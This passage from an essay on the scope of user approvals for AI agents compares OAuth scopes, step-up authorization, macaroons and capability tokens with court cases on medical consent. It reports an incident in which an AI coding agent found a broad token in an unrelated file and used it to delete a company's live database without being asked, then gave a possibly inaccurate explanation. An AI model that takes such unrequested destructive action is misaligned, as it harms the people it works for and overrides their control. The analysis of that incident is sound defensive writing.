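5. When the access token expires, the app can use a *refresh token*, if it has one, to get another without asking the manager.

The app never learns the manager's password. *Login and Tokens*, from Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases, gives typical limits. The code works once, and the access token lasts an hour. That limits how long a thief could use a stolen access token, but the manager's approval can last longer because the app can use a refresh token to get new access tokens. If a user withdraws an app's access, Railway cancels the refresh token immediately, but an access token the app already holds can work for up to another hour.

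A scope is a class approval. Let *A*(*s*) be the set of calls that the service allows for scope *s*. A token with *n* scopes then carries the grant

*G* = *A*(*s*₁) ∪ *A*(*s*₂) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*s*ₙ).

The manager decides whether to accept the scopes, but the service has already decided what each *A*(*s*) contains, without knowing what the manager wants the app to do. Some services offer a further choice. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* describes a consent screen where the user picks which projects the app can reach. But Railway may skip this screen if the user has already approved the same scopes or broader ones, so the user might not be able to change the selection then.

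### Why scopes are often wider than the task

For *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) installed 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and compared the access each one requested with what it seemed to need. They found that 50 of the apps (81%) requested too much. Many apps that work with Google Drive, for example, asked for extensive permission to change files when they needed only certain folders or file types. The researchers inferred each app's needs from its description, so they may have missed legitimate needs that it left out.

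Developers often have to request more access than they need. Uber has a feature that finds travel plans in flight confirmation emails, but it has to request access to all of a user's email because Gmail offers no narrower scope that would work. Another app needs only receipts. It would be hard for Google to define a scope for every such purpose and for developers to learn them all.

Developers can also request more access than they need, or keep access they no longer use. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to software that connects agents to outside services, describes a server that starts with permission to read code. Its developers later add a feature that needs permission to change code. When they remove the feature, the server keeps that permission, and anyone who steals its credentials can change the code.

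Users then have to accept or refuse the bundle. Li, Tian and Jin point out that someone who wants Zoom to read their Google calendar must also let it change the calendar. In their online study with 100 people, participants were 56 to 78% less likely to refuse narrower requests than conventional OAuth ones. Narrow scopes could therefore help developers as well as users.

OAuth also often gives apps access at times when they don't need it. Of the 62 apps, 43 needed data only during installation or when the user did something, and the other 19 needed it on a schedule. Yet a typical OAuth grant lets an app fetch data at any time, and most services end the grant only if the app hasn't used it for six months.

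### How well broad scopes describe a tool

Yan tested how much detail broad scopes lose. Three people labeled 120 agent tools by what each could do, such as read, create, delete, send or spend. A tool could have several labels. Yan compared four automatic ways to assign these labels. One of them, an OAuth-style method, gave each tool a "read", "write" or "admin" scope and expanded that scope into a fixed set of labels.

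| Method | All labels correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Matching words such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Copying the most similar tool's labels | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| OAuth-style scope | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The OAuth-style method identified the main action for 91 of the 120 tools but got every label right for only 20. For the other 71 of those 91, it included actions the tool couldn't take, left some out, or both. A user who approved such a scope would have a fair idea of the tool's purpose but a poor idea of everything it could do. Matching words in the tool's name and description did better, so the scopes lost information that the name and description already contained.

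The test's design explains part of the low score. With three scopes, the method can produce only three sets of labels, so it can't exactly match a tool with any other set. Real services often have more than three scopes, so the 16.7% score doesn't measure how well Google's or Microsoft's scopes describe their tools. Yan also chose many tools because they were ambiguous or could do serious harm.

The language model is also unreliable. After Yan refined its instructions using 20 of the tools, it got all the labels right for 69.0% of the remaining 100. When it labeled ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave five of them different action labels in different runs. A service, by contrast, can apply a broad scope the same way every time. It seems sensible to use a model to explain a tool to the approver, but to leave enforcement to fixed rules.

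### The invoice payment in two forms

A bank might offer a scope for making payments. To pay the 1,840-euro invoice, the agent's software would request it like this:

`scope=payments:write`

If the manager agrees, the token covers every payment the bank lets the manager's apps make, to anyone and for any amount. The consent screen can't show the payee because the request doesn't include one.

RFC 9396, which the IETF published in 2023, lets the software send a structured description instead. The bank defines the fields, so the exact names vary, but a request for this payment could look like this:

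```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "1840.00"},
    "creditorName": "(supplier)",
    "creditorAccount": {"iban": "(account number)"},
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 4711"
  }
]
```

The bank can now show the manager the amount, payee and invoice number, and refuse any payment that differs. The standard requires the bank to reject any type of request it doesn't recognize, so it can't silently ignore a restriction it doesn't understand. The square brackets hold a list, so one request could contain all forty March invoices. The bank still has to make sure the agent can make each payment only once.

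The advantage of a structured request is that it can express a restriction, but the request isn't necessarily narrow. The bank could define a type with fields for a list of suppliers and a maximum amount, and approving such a request would be a class approval.

Services have been slow to offer this. Li, Tian and Jin explain that a service must change its interface without breaking existing apps and give developers plenty of warning before retiring the old version. Their system, OAuthHub, avoids the wait by running on the user's phone or computer. It still gets broad access from Google, but keeps that access on the user's device and gives the app only the part the user approved.

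### Adding access during a job

Another remedy is to request scopes only when the agent needs them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026) recommends this for MCP. It builds on OAuth 2.1, which IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists as a draft dated March 2026.

Suppose the invoice agent connects to an accounting server. The server refuses the first request and replies that it needs the scope `invoices:read`. The agent's software asks the manager for that scope and tries again. When the agent later attempts a payment, the server replies that the token lacks the required scope, `payments:write`. The manager then sees a second consent screen, when the reason for the request is clear. The protocol's term for this is "step-up authorization".

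Access can grow this way but doesn't shrink again. If *S* is the set of scopes the software has already requested and *R* is the set the server now requires, the software should request

*S*′ = *S* ∪ *R*.

This lets the agent keep its access to the invoices when it gains permission to pay. But the procedure doesn't remove `payments:write` after the payment, so the same token may cover the next payment too. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a live database using a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and MCP gives the server no standard way to require a person's confirmation first, so the deletion goes ahead.

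The starting scopes can also be too wide. If the server doesn't specify what the first request needs, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's public list. Under the protocol, that list is supposed to contain only the basics, but whether it does depends on whoever wrote the server.

Products may also handle additional consent badly. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a Cursor user complained that the program offered no way to add a scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and start again. After doing that a few times, most people would probably rather approve everything at the start.

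Even a well-chosen scope doesn't tie consent to one action. Li and colleagues explain that MCP leaves consent for individual tool calls to the application running the agent.

MCP does limit where a token works. The software must name the server it wants a token for, and every other server must reject that token. This would stop the agent from using its accounting token at the bank. However, many servers hold a second token of their own, and narrowing the agent's token doesn't narrow that one. A server for the note-taking app Notion, for instance, needs a second token to fetch the user's notes. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 68.1% of the OAuth-enabled servers in a subset of 119 worked this way.

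### Passing access to a helper

If the invoice agent hands one payment to a helper agent, the helper needs access too. Giving it a copy of the invoice agent's token would let it make every payment the invoice agent can. RFC 8693, published in 2020, describes an alternative called *token exchange*. The invoice agent sends its token to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and requests a new one with fewer scopes. The new token can record that the helper is acting for the manager. But the invoice agent has to request fewer scopes, and the server's rules determine what the helper gets.

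Several proposals adapt OAuth to agents. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) adds a field to the authorization request that identifies the agent, so that the user can consent to a particular agent as well as to the app it runs in. A later version (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) expired in February 2026 without becoming a standard. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) instead combines existing parts of OAuth, using token exchange to narrow what each agent can do and tying every token to its holder so that a stolen copy is useless. These are individual drafts, and nobody appears to have tested whether they change what users approve.

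### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its access even if nobody steals its token. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a classic case involving a compiler at Tymshare. The compiler could write to a system folder because it stored usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same folder. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

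The compiler acted for both the company, which gave it permission, and the user, who gave it the file name. The computer had no way to detect that the permission wasn't meant for that file. An AI agent is often in the same position. A forger can't move money out of the company's account, but the invoice agent can, and it may take the account number from the forged invoice. *MCP-38* describes a similar problem in servers that several clients share, where a client with few permissions gets its request carried out with the server's much wider ones.

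Hardy's solution was *capabilities*. A capability both identifies a resource and permits its use, so a program receives the two together. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. The user had no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't have given the compiler one.

A token with the scope `payments:write` is a poor capability because it permits payments without identifying any payee. A capability to pay 1,840 euros to one supplier for invoice 4711 leaves no payee, amount or invoice for an attacker to choose. If the agent held forty such capabilities, someone might trick it into using one too early, but the money could go only to payees the manager had approved.

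### A token that can only get narrower

*Attenuation* means making a narrower grant from a wider one before passing it on. With token exchange, each attenuation requires a request to the authorization server. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues describe a token that any holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

The method uses a *keyed hash*, *H*(*k*, *m*), a short code computed from a message *m* and a secret key *k*. Anyone with both can compute the code. Without *k*, nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new message or work backward from a code to find *k*.

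The bank has a secret key *K*. It starts a token by choosing an identifier and computing the first signature:

*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier).

To add a restriction *r*₁, it uses the old signature as the key for the next one. In general,

*s*ᵢ = *H*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

The token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the last signature. The earlier signatures aren't in it. Suppose the manager lets the main agent pay any supplier on the March list up to 2,000 euros until Friday, and the main agent then passes one payment to a helper:

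| Added by | Restriction | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | None yet | *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier) |
| Bank | *r*₁: payee is on the March list | *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *r*₁) |
| Bank | *r*₂: at most 2,000 euros per payment | *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *r*₂) |
| Bank | *r*₃: before Friday at 18:00 | *s*₃ = *H*(*s*₂, *r*₃) |
| Main agent | *r*₄: invoice 4711 only | *s*₄ = *H*(*s*₃, *r*₄) |
| Main agent | *r*₅: exactly 1,840 euros to this supplier | *s*₅ = *H*(*s*₄, *r*₅) |

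The main agent holds *s*₃, so it can compute *s*₄ and *s*₅ itself. It gives the helper the identifier, the five restrictions and *s*₅. When the helper asks for the payment, the bank starts from *K* and recomputes the whole chain. If its result matches *s*₅, nobody has altered the list, and the bank then checks the payment against every restriction.

A dishonest helper might want to pay itself. To remove *r*₅, it would have to present *s*₄, which it never received and can't compute from *s*₅. To replace *r*₅ with its own account number, it would need *s*₄ as the key. It can add a sixth restriction, such as "at most 5,000 euros", but the bank still enforces the fifth, so this achieves nothing. Each step therefore gives

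*G*ᵢ = *G*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ {*a* : *a* satisfies *r*ᵢ} ⊆ *G*ᵢ₋₁.

With OAuth's step-up procedure, new consent forms a union with the old grant, while a new restriction in a macaroon forms an intersection.

Macaroons can also require another approval. One kind of restriction makes the token valid only together with a second token from a named service. Before handing the helper a token for a large payment, the main agent could add the restriction "only with a fresh confirmation from the manager's phone." The helper would then have to get that confirmation before the bank would pay.

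The chain doesn't show whether the manager's first grant was too wide, and the main agent has to narrow that grant itself before passing it on. If it passes on its own token with *s*₃, the helper gets all of the main agent's authority. A helper that runs on the same computer and can read the main agent's files may also find *s*₃ there. The chain doesn't count uses, so the bank has to record that it has already paid invoice 4711.

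Researchers have begun to use these ideas for AI agents. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which issues macaroons after a model has chosen permissions to fit the task. The keyed hash stops a helper from widening its permissions, but can't correct a model that chose too many. According to Michael and Roesner, MiniScope treats choosing permissions as an optimization problem and searches for the smallest set sufficient for the task. It also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. In SUDP, a separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved.

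### A test of approval tokens

Yang Wang designed a token for programming agents that ties an approval to details such as the agent, session and command. *Approval Laundering* examined 118 runs in which Claude Code had worked without the token and checked whether the token would have blocked the calls that caused drift.

| What changed | Drift without the token | Drift with the token |
|---|---|---|
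| The agent using the approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Side effects of an approved test command | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Side effects of an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| The description shown to the approver | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token stopped misuse by other agents because a helper's identity differs from the one in the token. It did not stop the test command, which matched the approval in every field and then read a file that wasn't listed in any of them. It blocked only one of the nine commits, the one with the added status request, because the other eight matched the approved text exactly.

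The result for sessions is weaker than it looks because Claude Code doesn't record which session an allow rule came from, so Yang Wang had to put a made-up session in the token.

Replaying old runs also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal, so Yang Wang ran a few new ones. The token check refused the unapproved use in all three runs with a helper and all three with a session mismatch, but none of the agents finished the job. In the helper runs, the user had asked the main agent to delegate the script, so the check blocked something the user wanted, because the main agent had no way to give the helper a narrower token. The original grant would have to allow helpers, since a token tied to the main agent stays tied to it even if a restriction is added.

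One new run with the commit shows the other weakness especially well. The check refused five of the agent's six commands, including harmless requests to view the project's status. It allowed the sixth, the approved commit, which again contained the unwanted notes.

The prototype also stored its secret key in a file that the agent's own user account could read. An agent that found the key could have made its own tokens, although Yang Wang didn't test whether an agent would do this. In the macaroon example, the bank keeps the key.

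### The database an agent deleted

An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. It ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

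The agent needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the Railway account. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and Crane had to fall back on a copy three months old. Customers arrived at car rental companies to collect vehicles, and the companies had no record of who they were.

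In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered all the data. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit tokens and that each one was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Railway did warn on an older page, *Public API Reference*, that a token tied to a personal account could reach all of the user's resources.

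Both have a point. Railway now lists three kinds of API token, and the narrowest covers one environment in one project, so Crane could apparently have limited the token to part of the account. But none of the three is limited to one kind of operation, so Crane couldn't have created a token that could only manage domains.

That matters for deciding whether the token's breadth caused the loss, because some narrower tokens would have helped and others probably wouldn't:

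| If this had been different | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The token worked only for web domains | Railway refuses the deletion |
| The token worked only in the test environment | Railway probably refuses, but the token can't manage live domains |
| The token worked only in the live environment | The agent can probably still delete the database |
| The agent couldn't read the file with the token | No deletion, unless the agent finds another token |
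| A person had to approve the exact command | Depends on whether they recognize the volume from its ID |
| Railway waited 48 hours before deleting | The company can undo the deletion |

The token's breadth was therefore one necessary cause, but the agent's bad decision came first. The agent chose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete, and searched for a way to do it. Because the token was so broad, that decision led to the loss of the database. The loss was hard to reverse because the command the agent used took effect immediately. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway has since added the same delay to that command.

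The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation may be wrong, since a model can give a plausible account of its behavior that doesn't match the actual cause. Either way, the confused deputy problem applies to the command. The agent supplied the volume's ID, the token supplied the permission, and Railway could not tell that Crane had intended the token for something else. A capability limited to PocketOS's web domains would have given the agent no power over any volume, whatever ID it entered.

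Crane had also given the agent rules against destructive actions, but those were only instructions to the model, and Railway enforced only the token's limits. A narrower approval in Cursor would also have gone unenforced unless Cursor had checked the command that contacted Railway. If an agent can find a powerful token in a file, what it can do depends as much on that token as on what the user approved.

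## What does medical consent show?

The PocketOS token let the agent do almost anything in the Railway account. Similarly, nothing physically stops a surgeon from doing more to an unconscious patient than the patient agreed to. The limits come from the law and the profession's own rules, and courts have spent more than a century deciding how far a patient's consent extends. In many of these cases the surgeon was skillful and meant well, so the dispute was only about what the patient had authorized.

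### What makes consent informed

*Informed consent* has five parts. The patient must be capable of making the decision, and the doctor must disclose what matters to it. The patient must also understand the information, decide without coercion, and agree to the procedure the doctor described. According to the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), patients need enough information to weigh the proposed treatment against their other options in light of their own circumstances.

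No doctor can disclose everything, so courts needed a standard. In *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), a patient had a massive stroke during or just after an operation on an artery. The surgeon had operated competently but hadn't adequately warned of this risk, according to *Reasonable patient standard*, guidance from the CMPA, an association that defends Canadian doctors. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the patient's compensation because a reasonable person in similar circumstances, properly warned, would not have chosen the surgery. British law moved in the same direction with the 2015 *Montgomery* decision, which *The Changing Face of Pre-Operative Medical Disclosure* says arguably redefined the legal relationship between doctor and patient.

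*Reibl* also distinguished two complaints. A surgeon who operates without consent, or performs an operation other than the agreed one, commits *battery*, an unlawful touching, even if the patient benefits. A surgeon who performs the agreed operation but explains its risks badly is normally liable for negligence instead. Approval of an agent's action can go wrong in the same two ways. The agent can pay the wrong supplier, or it can pay the right one when nobody has told the manager about the automatic reorder.

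### Surgery on the other ear

In a Minnesota case from 1905, a woman agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear more thoroughly than he had been able to before and found it in worse condition than the right. He decided the right ear didn't need the operation and operated on the left instead. The surgery was skillful, but she claimed it had badly damaged her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this was too much and ordered a new trial.

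The state's supreme court upheld that order but refused to decide the case in the surgeon's favor. Justice Brown wrote in *Mohr v. Williams* that a patient who weighs the risks and agrees authorizes the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". A jury would have to decide whether the patient had somehow agreed to the operation on her left ear, or whether it was an emergency. When the case came back, Lewis (1906) restated that if the surgeon had no authority, the operation was assault and battery, and the damages depended on the injury it caused.

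The patient presumably wanted to hear better, and consent to that goal would have covered whichever ear needed surgery more. But she had weighed the risks of an operation on her right ear, and she thought nothing was wrong with her left.

The surgeon also argued that her family doctor had consented for her. The doctor was in the operating room at her request, examined the left ear, agreed with the diagnosis and raised no objection. Brown answered that she had wanted him there to calm her fears, and that nothing showed he had authority to agree to a different operation. So an expert can be right about the next step without being entitled to approve it. Likewise, a second model that reviews an agent's actions isn't entitled to approve them for the user unless the user has chosen to let it decide. Even then, the user should know which decisions they have handed over.

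### Necessary now, or only convenient

Surgeons do sometimes find problems that can't wait. *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency* describes *Marshall v. Curry*, a 1933 Canadian case in which a surgeon operating on a hernia found that the patient's left testicle was severely damaged and that he had to remove it to treat the hernia. Neither he nor the patient had anticipated this. The patient sued, but the court dismissed the claim because the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life.

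*Murray v. McMurchy* (1949) had the opposite outcome. According to Ruchi, a doctor performing a Caesarean section noticed fibroid tumors in the patient's uterus. He tied her fallopian tubes, which sterilized her, because he thought another pregnancy might be dangerous. Her husband had signed a general consent form. The court in British Columbia awarded her $3,000 because the tumors posed no immediate danger and the decision to give up having children was hers. It didn't award punitive damages because the doctor had meant well.

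The danger lay in a future pregnancy, so she had time to wake up, hear about the tumors and decide whether to be sterilized. Waiting would have been less convenient than sterilizing her during the Caesarean, because she would have needed another operation if she had agreed.

A North Carolina court gave surgeons more freedom. A patient had agreed to have her appendix removed, and during the operation the surgeon punctured enlarged cysts on her left ovary that he considered potentially dangerous. In *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott*, Chief Justice Barnhill (1956) held that consent to major internal surgery is general unless there is proof otherwise. Under the ruling, the surgeon may treat any abnormal condition in the area of the original incision if sound surgical judgment requires it, the patient can't consent at the time, and nobody with authority to consent for the patient is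 immediately available.

Barnhill argued that courts had developed the strict rule before anesthesia, when a patient was usually awake during an operation and could answer questions. A modern patient is unconscious, and relatives may be several floors away. Surgeons often can't complete a diagnosis until they have made the incision. He asked whether the surgeon should have left the patient on the table while he searched for a relative and disinfected himself again before puncturing the cysts, or closed the incision and told her about them after she recovered.

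By the standard in *Murray*, the cysts could probably have waited too. The results are easier to reconcile than the rules, because puncturing a small cyst is much less serious for a patient than sterilization. But Barnhill's rule depends on location and surgical judgment, and the fallopian tubes are also close to the incision in a Caesarean. A location can be a poor boundary for consent, just as a folder can be a poor boundary for an agent, because either can contain both trivial and irreplaceable things.

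Serving the original purpose isn't always enough either. In 1930, a Michigan court held a surgeon liable for taking tissue from a patient's thigh to repair a stiff finger. The patient had agreed to surgery on the finger, and the graft served the purpose of that surgery.

### When a surgeon may go further

The cases broadly support going beyond the agreed operation if all of these conditions hold:

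1. The surgeon discovers something that neither side had anticipated.
2. The patient can't answer, and nobody authorized to answer for them is available.
3. Waiting for an answer would endanger the patient's life or health.
4. The patient hasn't already refused the treatment.
5. The surgeon does no more than the danger requires.

Barnhill would relax the third condition, while *Chambers v. Nottebaum*, decided the following year, keeps it in its version of the rule. The fifth matters because an emergency doesn't turn consent to one operation into consent to everything that might help. A patient who will wake up in an hour should still make any decision that can wait that long.

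The fourth condition can rule out treatment even when it has a good chance of saving the patient's life. In *Malette*, a woman arrived at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car accident. A nurse found a signed card in her purse on which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood transfusions under any circumstances. The doctor gave her blood anyway, and may well have saved her life. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a $20,000 award against him. Judge Robins wrote that the emergency exception rests on an assumption about what a reasonable patient would want, and that a doctor can't rely on that assumption against the patient's own instructions.

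He also preferred to explain emergency treatment as a privilege that the law gives doctors rather than as implied consent. The distinction matters for agents because treating an emergency as implied approval can make each emergency seem to show that the user agreed to more than they did. Treating the action as an exception leaves the scope of the original approval unchanged and requires the agent to report and justify what it did.

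Current British professional guidance is closer to *Murray* than to Barnhill. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them in *Decision making and consent* (2020) not to exceed the scope of a patient's consent except in an emergency. It also encourages them to discuss foreseeable complications while the patient can still take part in the decision. The standard NHS consent form allows unplanned procedures only to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm to their health. It has a space where patients can list procedures they don't want carried out without further discussion.

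This is a good model for some agent approvals. Before the agent starts on the March invoices, the manager could say that it may pay a bill up to 20 euros above the order but must stop if a supplier's bank account has changed. Asking about these cases at the start takes one conversation, when the manager is already paying attention. That conversation can't cover cases that neither of them foresees, so the agent also needs to know what to do when nobody has mentioned a case. In *Mohr*, the surgeon needed permission for anything extra, whereas Barnhill left it to the patient to exclude what she didn't want. Anthropic's instruction to treat an agent's own choices as unauthorized until the user says otherwise follows *Mohr*.

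### One consent for many treatments or studies

A patient can consent once to a series of similar treatments. Someone starting chemotherapy, for example, usually agrees to a course of several cycles. Before each cycle, staff check the patient's blood and ask about side effects, and the patient can stop. If the doctors want to change the drugs, or if the aim changes from curing the cancer to controlling it, they need to discuss the treatment with the patient again. Regular contact makes it easy to notice when the original consent no longer covers a treatment.

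Medical research needs wider consent because scientists may keep a blood sample for decades and use it in studies that nobody has thought of yet. Under *broad consent*, a donor agrees to a general kind of research, and a committee usually decides which studies may use the sample. UK Biobank, for example, has samples from about 500,000 people who agreed to health-related research in general.

The case for broad consent is largely practical. If a sample bank of that size asked every donor about 100 studies a year, it would send 50 million requests. Many donors wouldn't reply, and those who did might differ from the rest in ways that distort the results. Each additional study usually poses little risk to the donor, and many people are happy to help research without choosing every project.

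The main objection to broad consent is that nobody can give informed consent to a study that doesn't exist yet. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, many of whom believed it was for diabetes research. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioral and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled in 2010 for $700,000 and returned the remaining samples. The form was broad enough to cover at least some of this work, but the donors hadn't understood it that way.

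With *dynamic consent*, donors use a website to see which studies would use their samples, choose which to allow, and change their minds later. They can also set a general preference and be asked only about studies that fall outside it. This gives donors more control and lets researchers explain each study once they know what it involves. But it costs more to run, favors people who are comfortable with computers, and brings back the problem of repeated requests. Researchers also need a rule for donors who never answer. If silence counts as "yes", donors who stop reading the messages have in effect given broad consent.

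US rules for federally funded research take a middle course by allowing broad consent to the use of identifiable samples, but only if the consent form describes the research clearly enough for a reasonable person to expect the kinds of studies that follow. Researchers must also tell donors that they may never hear about individual studies, including some they might have refused. A similar warning could be useful in a prompt that lets users "always allow" an agent's payments.

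Broad consent isn't a strong precedent for giving an agent wide authority without supervision. Many people accept it largely because a committee examines new uses of the samples. An agent's automatic reviewer has a similar role, but reviewers in the AmPermBench tests let through most of the unauthorized actions that reached them.

### When a patient has to decide again

Medical consent normally has no fixed expiry date and lasts until the patient withdraws it or something important changes. The General Medical Council tells doctors to check the decision again before treatment, especially if a lot of time has passed, the patient's condition or the proposed plan has changed, or there is new information about the treatment's risks or benefits. A patient who agreed to knee surgery in March might have much less pain by September, so the surgeon should check before operating, even with a signed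 consent form.

Refusals seem to last longer than consent. The card in *Malette* had no date, and the doctor wondered whether the patient still held the same beliefs or would have changed her mind after hearing that she might die. The court held that he needed evidence for such doubts to disregard the card. For agents, this suggests that a ban shouldn't expire just because a permission given on the same day would. An outdated ban usually leads to one more prompt for the user, while an outdated permission can lead to a payment they no longer want. In medicine, an outdated refusal can do much more harm, and courts still respect it.

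### One act, two descriptions

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), argue that people consent to an action under a description. Someone can agree to an act described in one way without agreeing to it described in another, even if both descriptions are true. If an invoice is forged, a manager who agrees to "pay this invoice" hasn't agreed to "send 1,840 euros to a forger", although both describe the same payment.

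In Alexi's *Kanis v. Sinclair*, a patient agreed to be sterilized by having her fallopian tubes clipped, because she believed that this method would be easier to reverse if she later wanted a child. The consent form mentioned only an operation that would sterilize her. The doctor cauterized the tubes instead. "Sterilization" accurately described what he did, but it left out the method, on which her decision depended.

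Suppose a user asks a programming agent to tidy up a project, and the agent requests permission to run `git clean -fdx`. The user doesn't understand the command but clicks "Yes". It permanently deletes files in the folder that git doesn't track, including those deliberately kept out of the project's history, such as a file of local passwords. The user agreed to run the command, and probably to tidy up, but not to permanently delete their passwords. The harness would still treat this as valid approval of the exact action.

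This argument would rule out all consent if it required a person to agree to every true description of an action, because those descriptions are endless. Manson and O'Neill accept that consent is never completely specific. They treat it as a way to waive particular obligations, such as a surgeon's duty not to cut someone, and the patient needs the information that matters to that waiver. To approve a command, a user would need to know what it deletes, changes or discloses, who receives anything it sends, and whether anyone can undo it, but not that `-x` is an option.

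The test for drift doesn't settle which effects an approval permits. Manson and O'Neill's view gives a stricter answer than a rule based on the text of a command. If the approver doesn't understand the text, their approval doesn't show that they accepted the loss of a password file, even if any experienced programmer would have foreseen it.

### What someone means and what they express

The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in *The Scope of Consent* (2021), asks what determines the range of actions a person permits. One possibility is the person's intention. On this view, the user who clicked "Yes" meant to get rid of clutter, so losing the passwords falls outside the consent. This protects people from their own misunderstandings, but nobody else can see their intentions, so an agent could do exactly what the user appeared to want and still exceed the approval.

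Scope could instead depend on what the person communicates, which is roughly the approach courts often take. Maragh, in *CED*, a Canadian legal encyclopedia, explains that consent to treatment doesn't have to be written or spoken if the patient's conduct reasonably leads a health professional to believe they have consented. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship* (1891), a passenger on a ship to Boston stood in a line for vaccination and held out her arm to the ship's doctor. She later sued, but the Massachusetts court held that the doctor could judge her consent only by what she did. She may have felt she had little choice, since passengers without a vaccination certificate faced quarantine.

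Dougherty accepts that consent has to be expressed in behavior, but concludes that its scope depends on the evidence relevant to interpreting that behavior. In the case of the `git clean` command, the click on "Yes" is only part of that evidence. The user had asked for tidying, the prompt didn't mention passwords, and the company that wrote the prompt may know that many of its users can't read such commands. On this evidence, it would be unreasonable to interpret the click as permission to destroy the passwords. If an experienced programmer had just asked for a completely clean folder, the same click could reasonably be interpreted as giving that permission.

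Two people who approve the same command can therefore give consent of different scope. A harness can't detect this difference, and letting the agent guess which kind of user it has would be risky. Stating plainly what the command will delete mostly removes the problem, because both users then agree to the same description.

A user's silence is weaker evidence of approval than a click. In *Mulloy v. Hop Sang*, a Canadian case from 1935, a man with an injured hand told the doctor not to amputate it. The doctor replied that he would be guided by what he found once the man was under anesthetic, and the man said nothing. CaseBriefsCo's *Mulloy v. Hop San* reports that the doctor found the hand beyond saving and removed it to prevent blood poisoning, and that two other physicians supported the decision. The court agreed that the operation was necessary but still awarded the man $50 for trespass.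 Similarly, an agent that writes "I'll also delete the old backups unless you object" has no approval if the user doesn't reply, particularly if the user had already told it to leave the backups alone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Barnhill gave surgeons more freedom because they couldn't ask an unconscious patient. An agent's user can usually answer a message, so Barnhill's reasoning supports a stricter rule for agents than for surgeons. An agent that finds an unexpected invoice can set it aside, finish the others and ask. If the manager has gone home, most payments can wait until morning.

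Some jobs are harder to interrupt. A surgeon can't leave an incision open overnight, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave customers unable to log in. For such jobs, the approver and the agent should agree on a safe stopping point before work begins. If an attacker is copying the company's files at 3:00, waiting for the manager could be worse than briefly disconnecting the server. Disconnecting it fits the emergency rule fairly well, provided the agent does only what will prevent the immediate harm and leaves the rest to a person.

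Surgeons are also accountable in ways that an agent isn't. They train for years, owe their patients legal duties, and can lose their savings or their license. Barnhill relied on an earlier New Jersey decision that treated the surgeon as the unconscious patient's representative, because the patient had chosen and trusted the surgeon and could rely on their skill. A user may have chosen an agent and trust it, but a court can't take away the agent's license or make it pay damages. The user, the company running the agent or its developer might have to pay, but that doesn't give the agent a comparable reason to be careful. Even with their accountability, surgeons don't get unlimited discretion, so it would be odd to give an agent more discretion than a surgeon because it means well.

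Medical consent also depends on decisions being rare. A patient might face one operation in several years and can spend 15 minutes discussing it. At that rate, approving forty invoices would take ten hours, compared with 11 minutes for the ordinary prompts that Hossain and colleagues timed. The full procedure is realistic only for the few actions that resemble surgery, such as deleting a live database or sending confidential files outside the company. Medicine also uses a simpler form of consent for minor procedures, so a patient can agree to a blood pressure reading by holding out an arm.

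Finally, patients mostly accept risks to their own bodies, while an office manager who approves an agent's actions is spending the company's money, and the agent may also handle information about employees, suppliers and customers. The manager can agree to let the agent read the payroll, but that doesn't mean the employees have consented to having their salaries sent to an outside service. The person reading an approval prompt may have no right to approve the action, however carefully the prompt describes it.

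## How can the right width be worked out for a given action?

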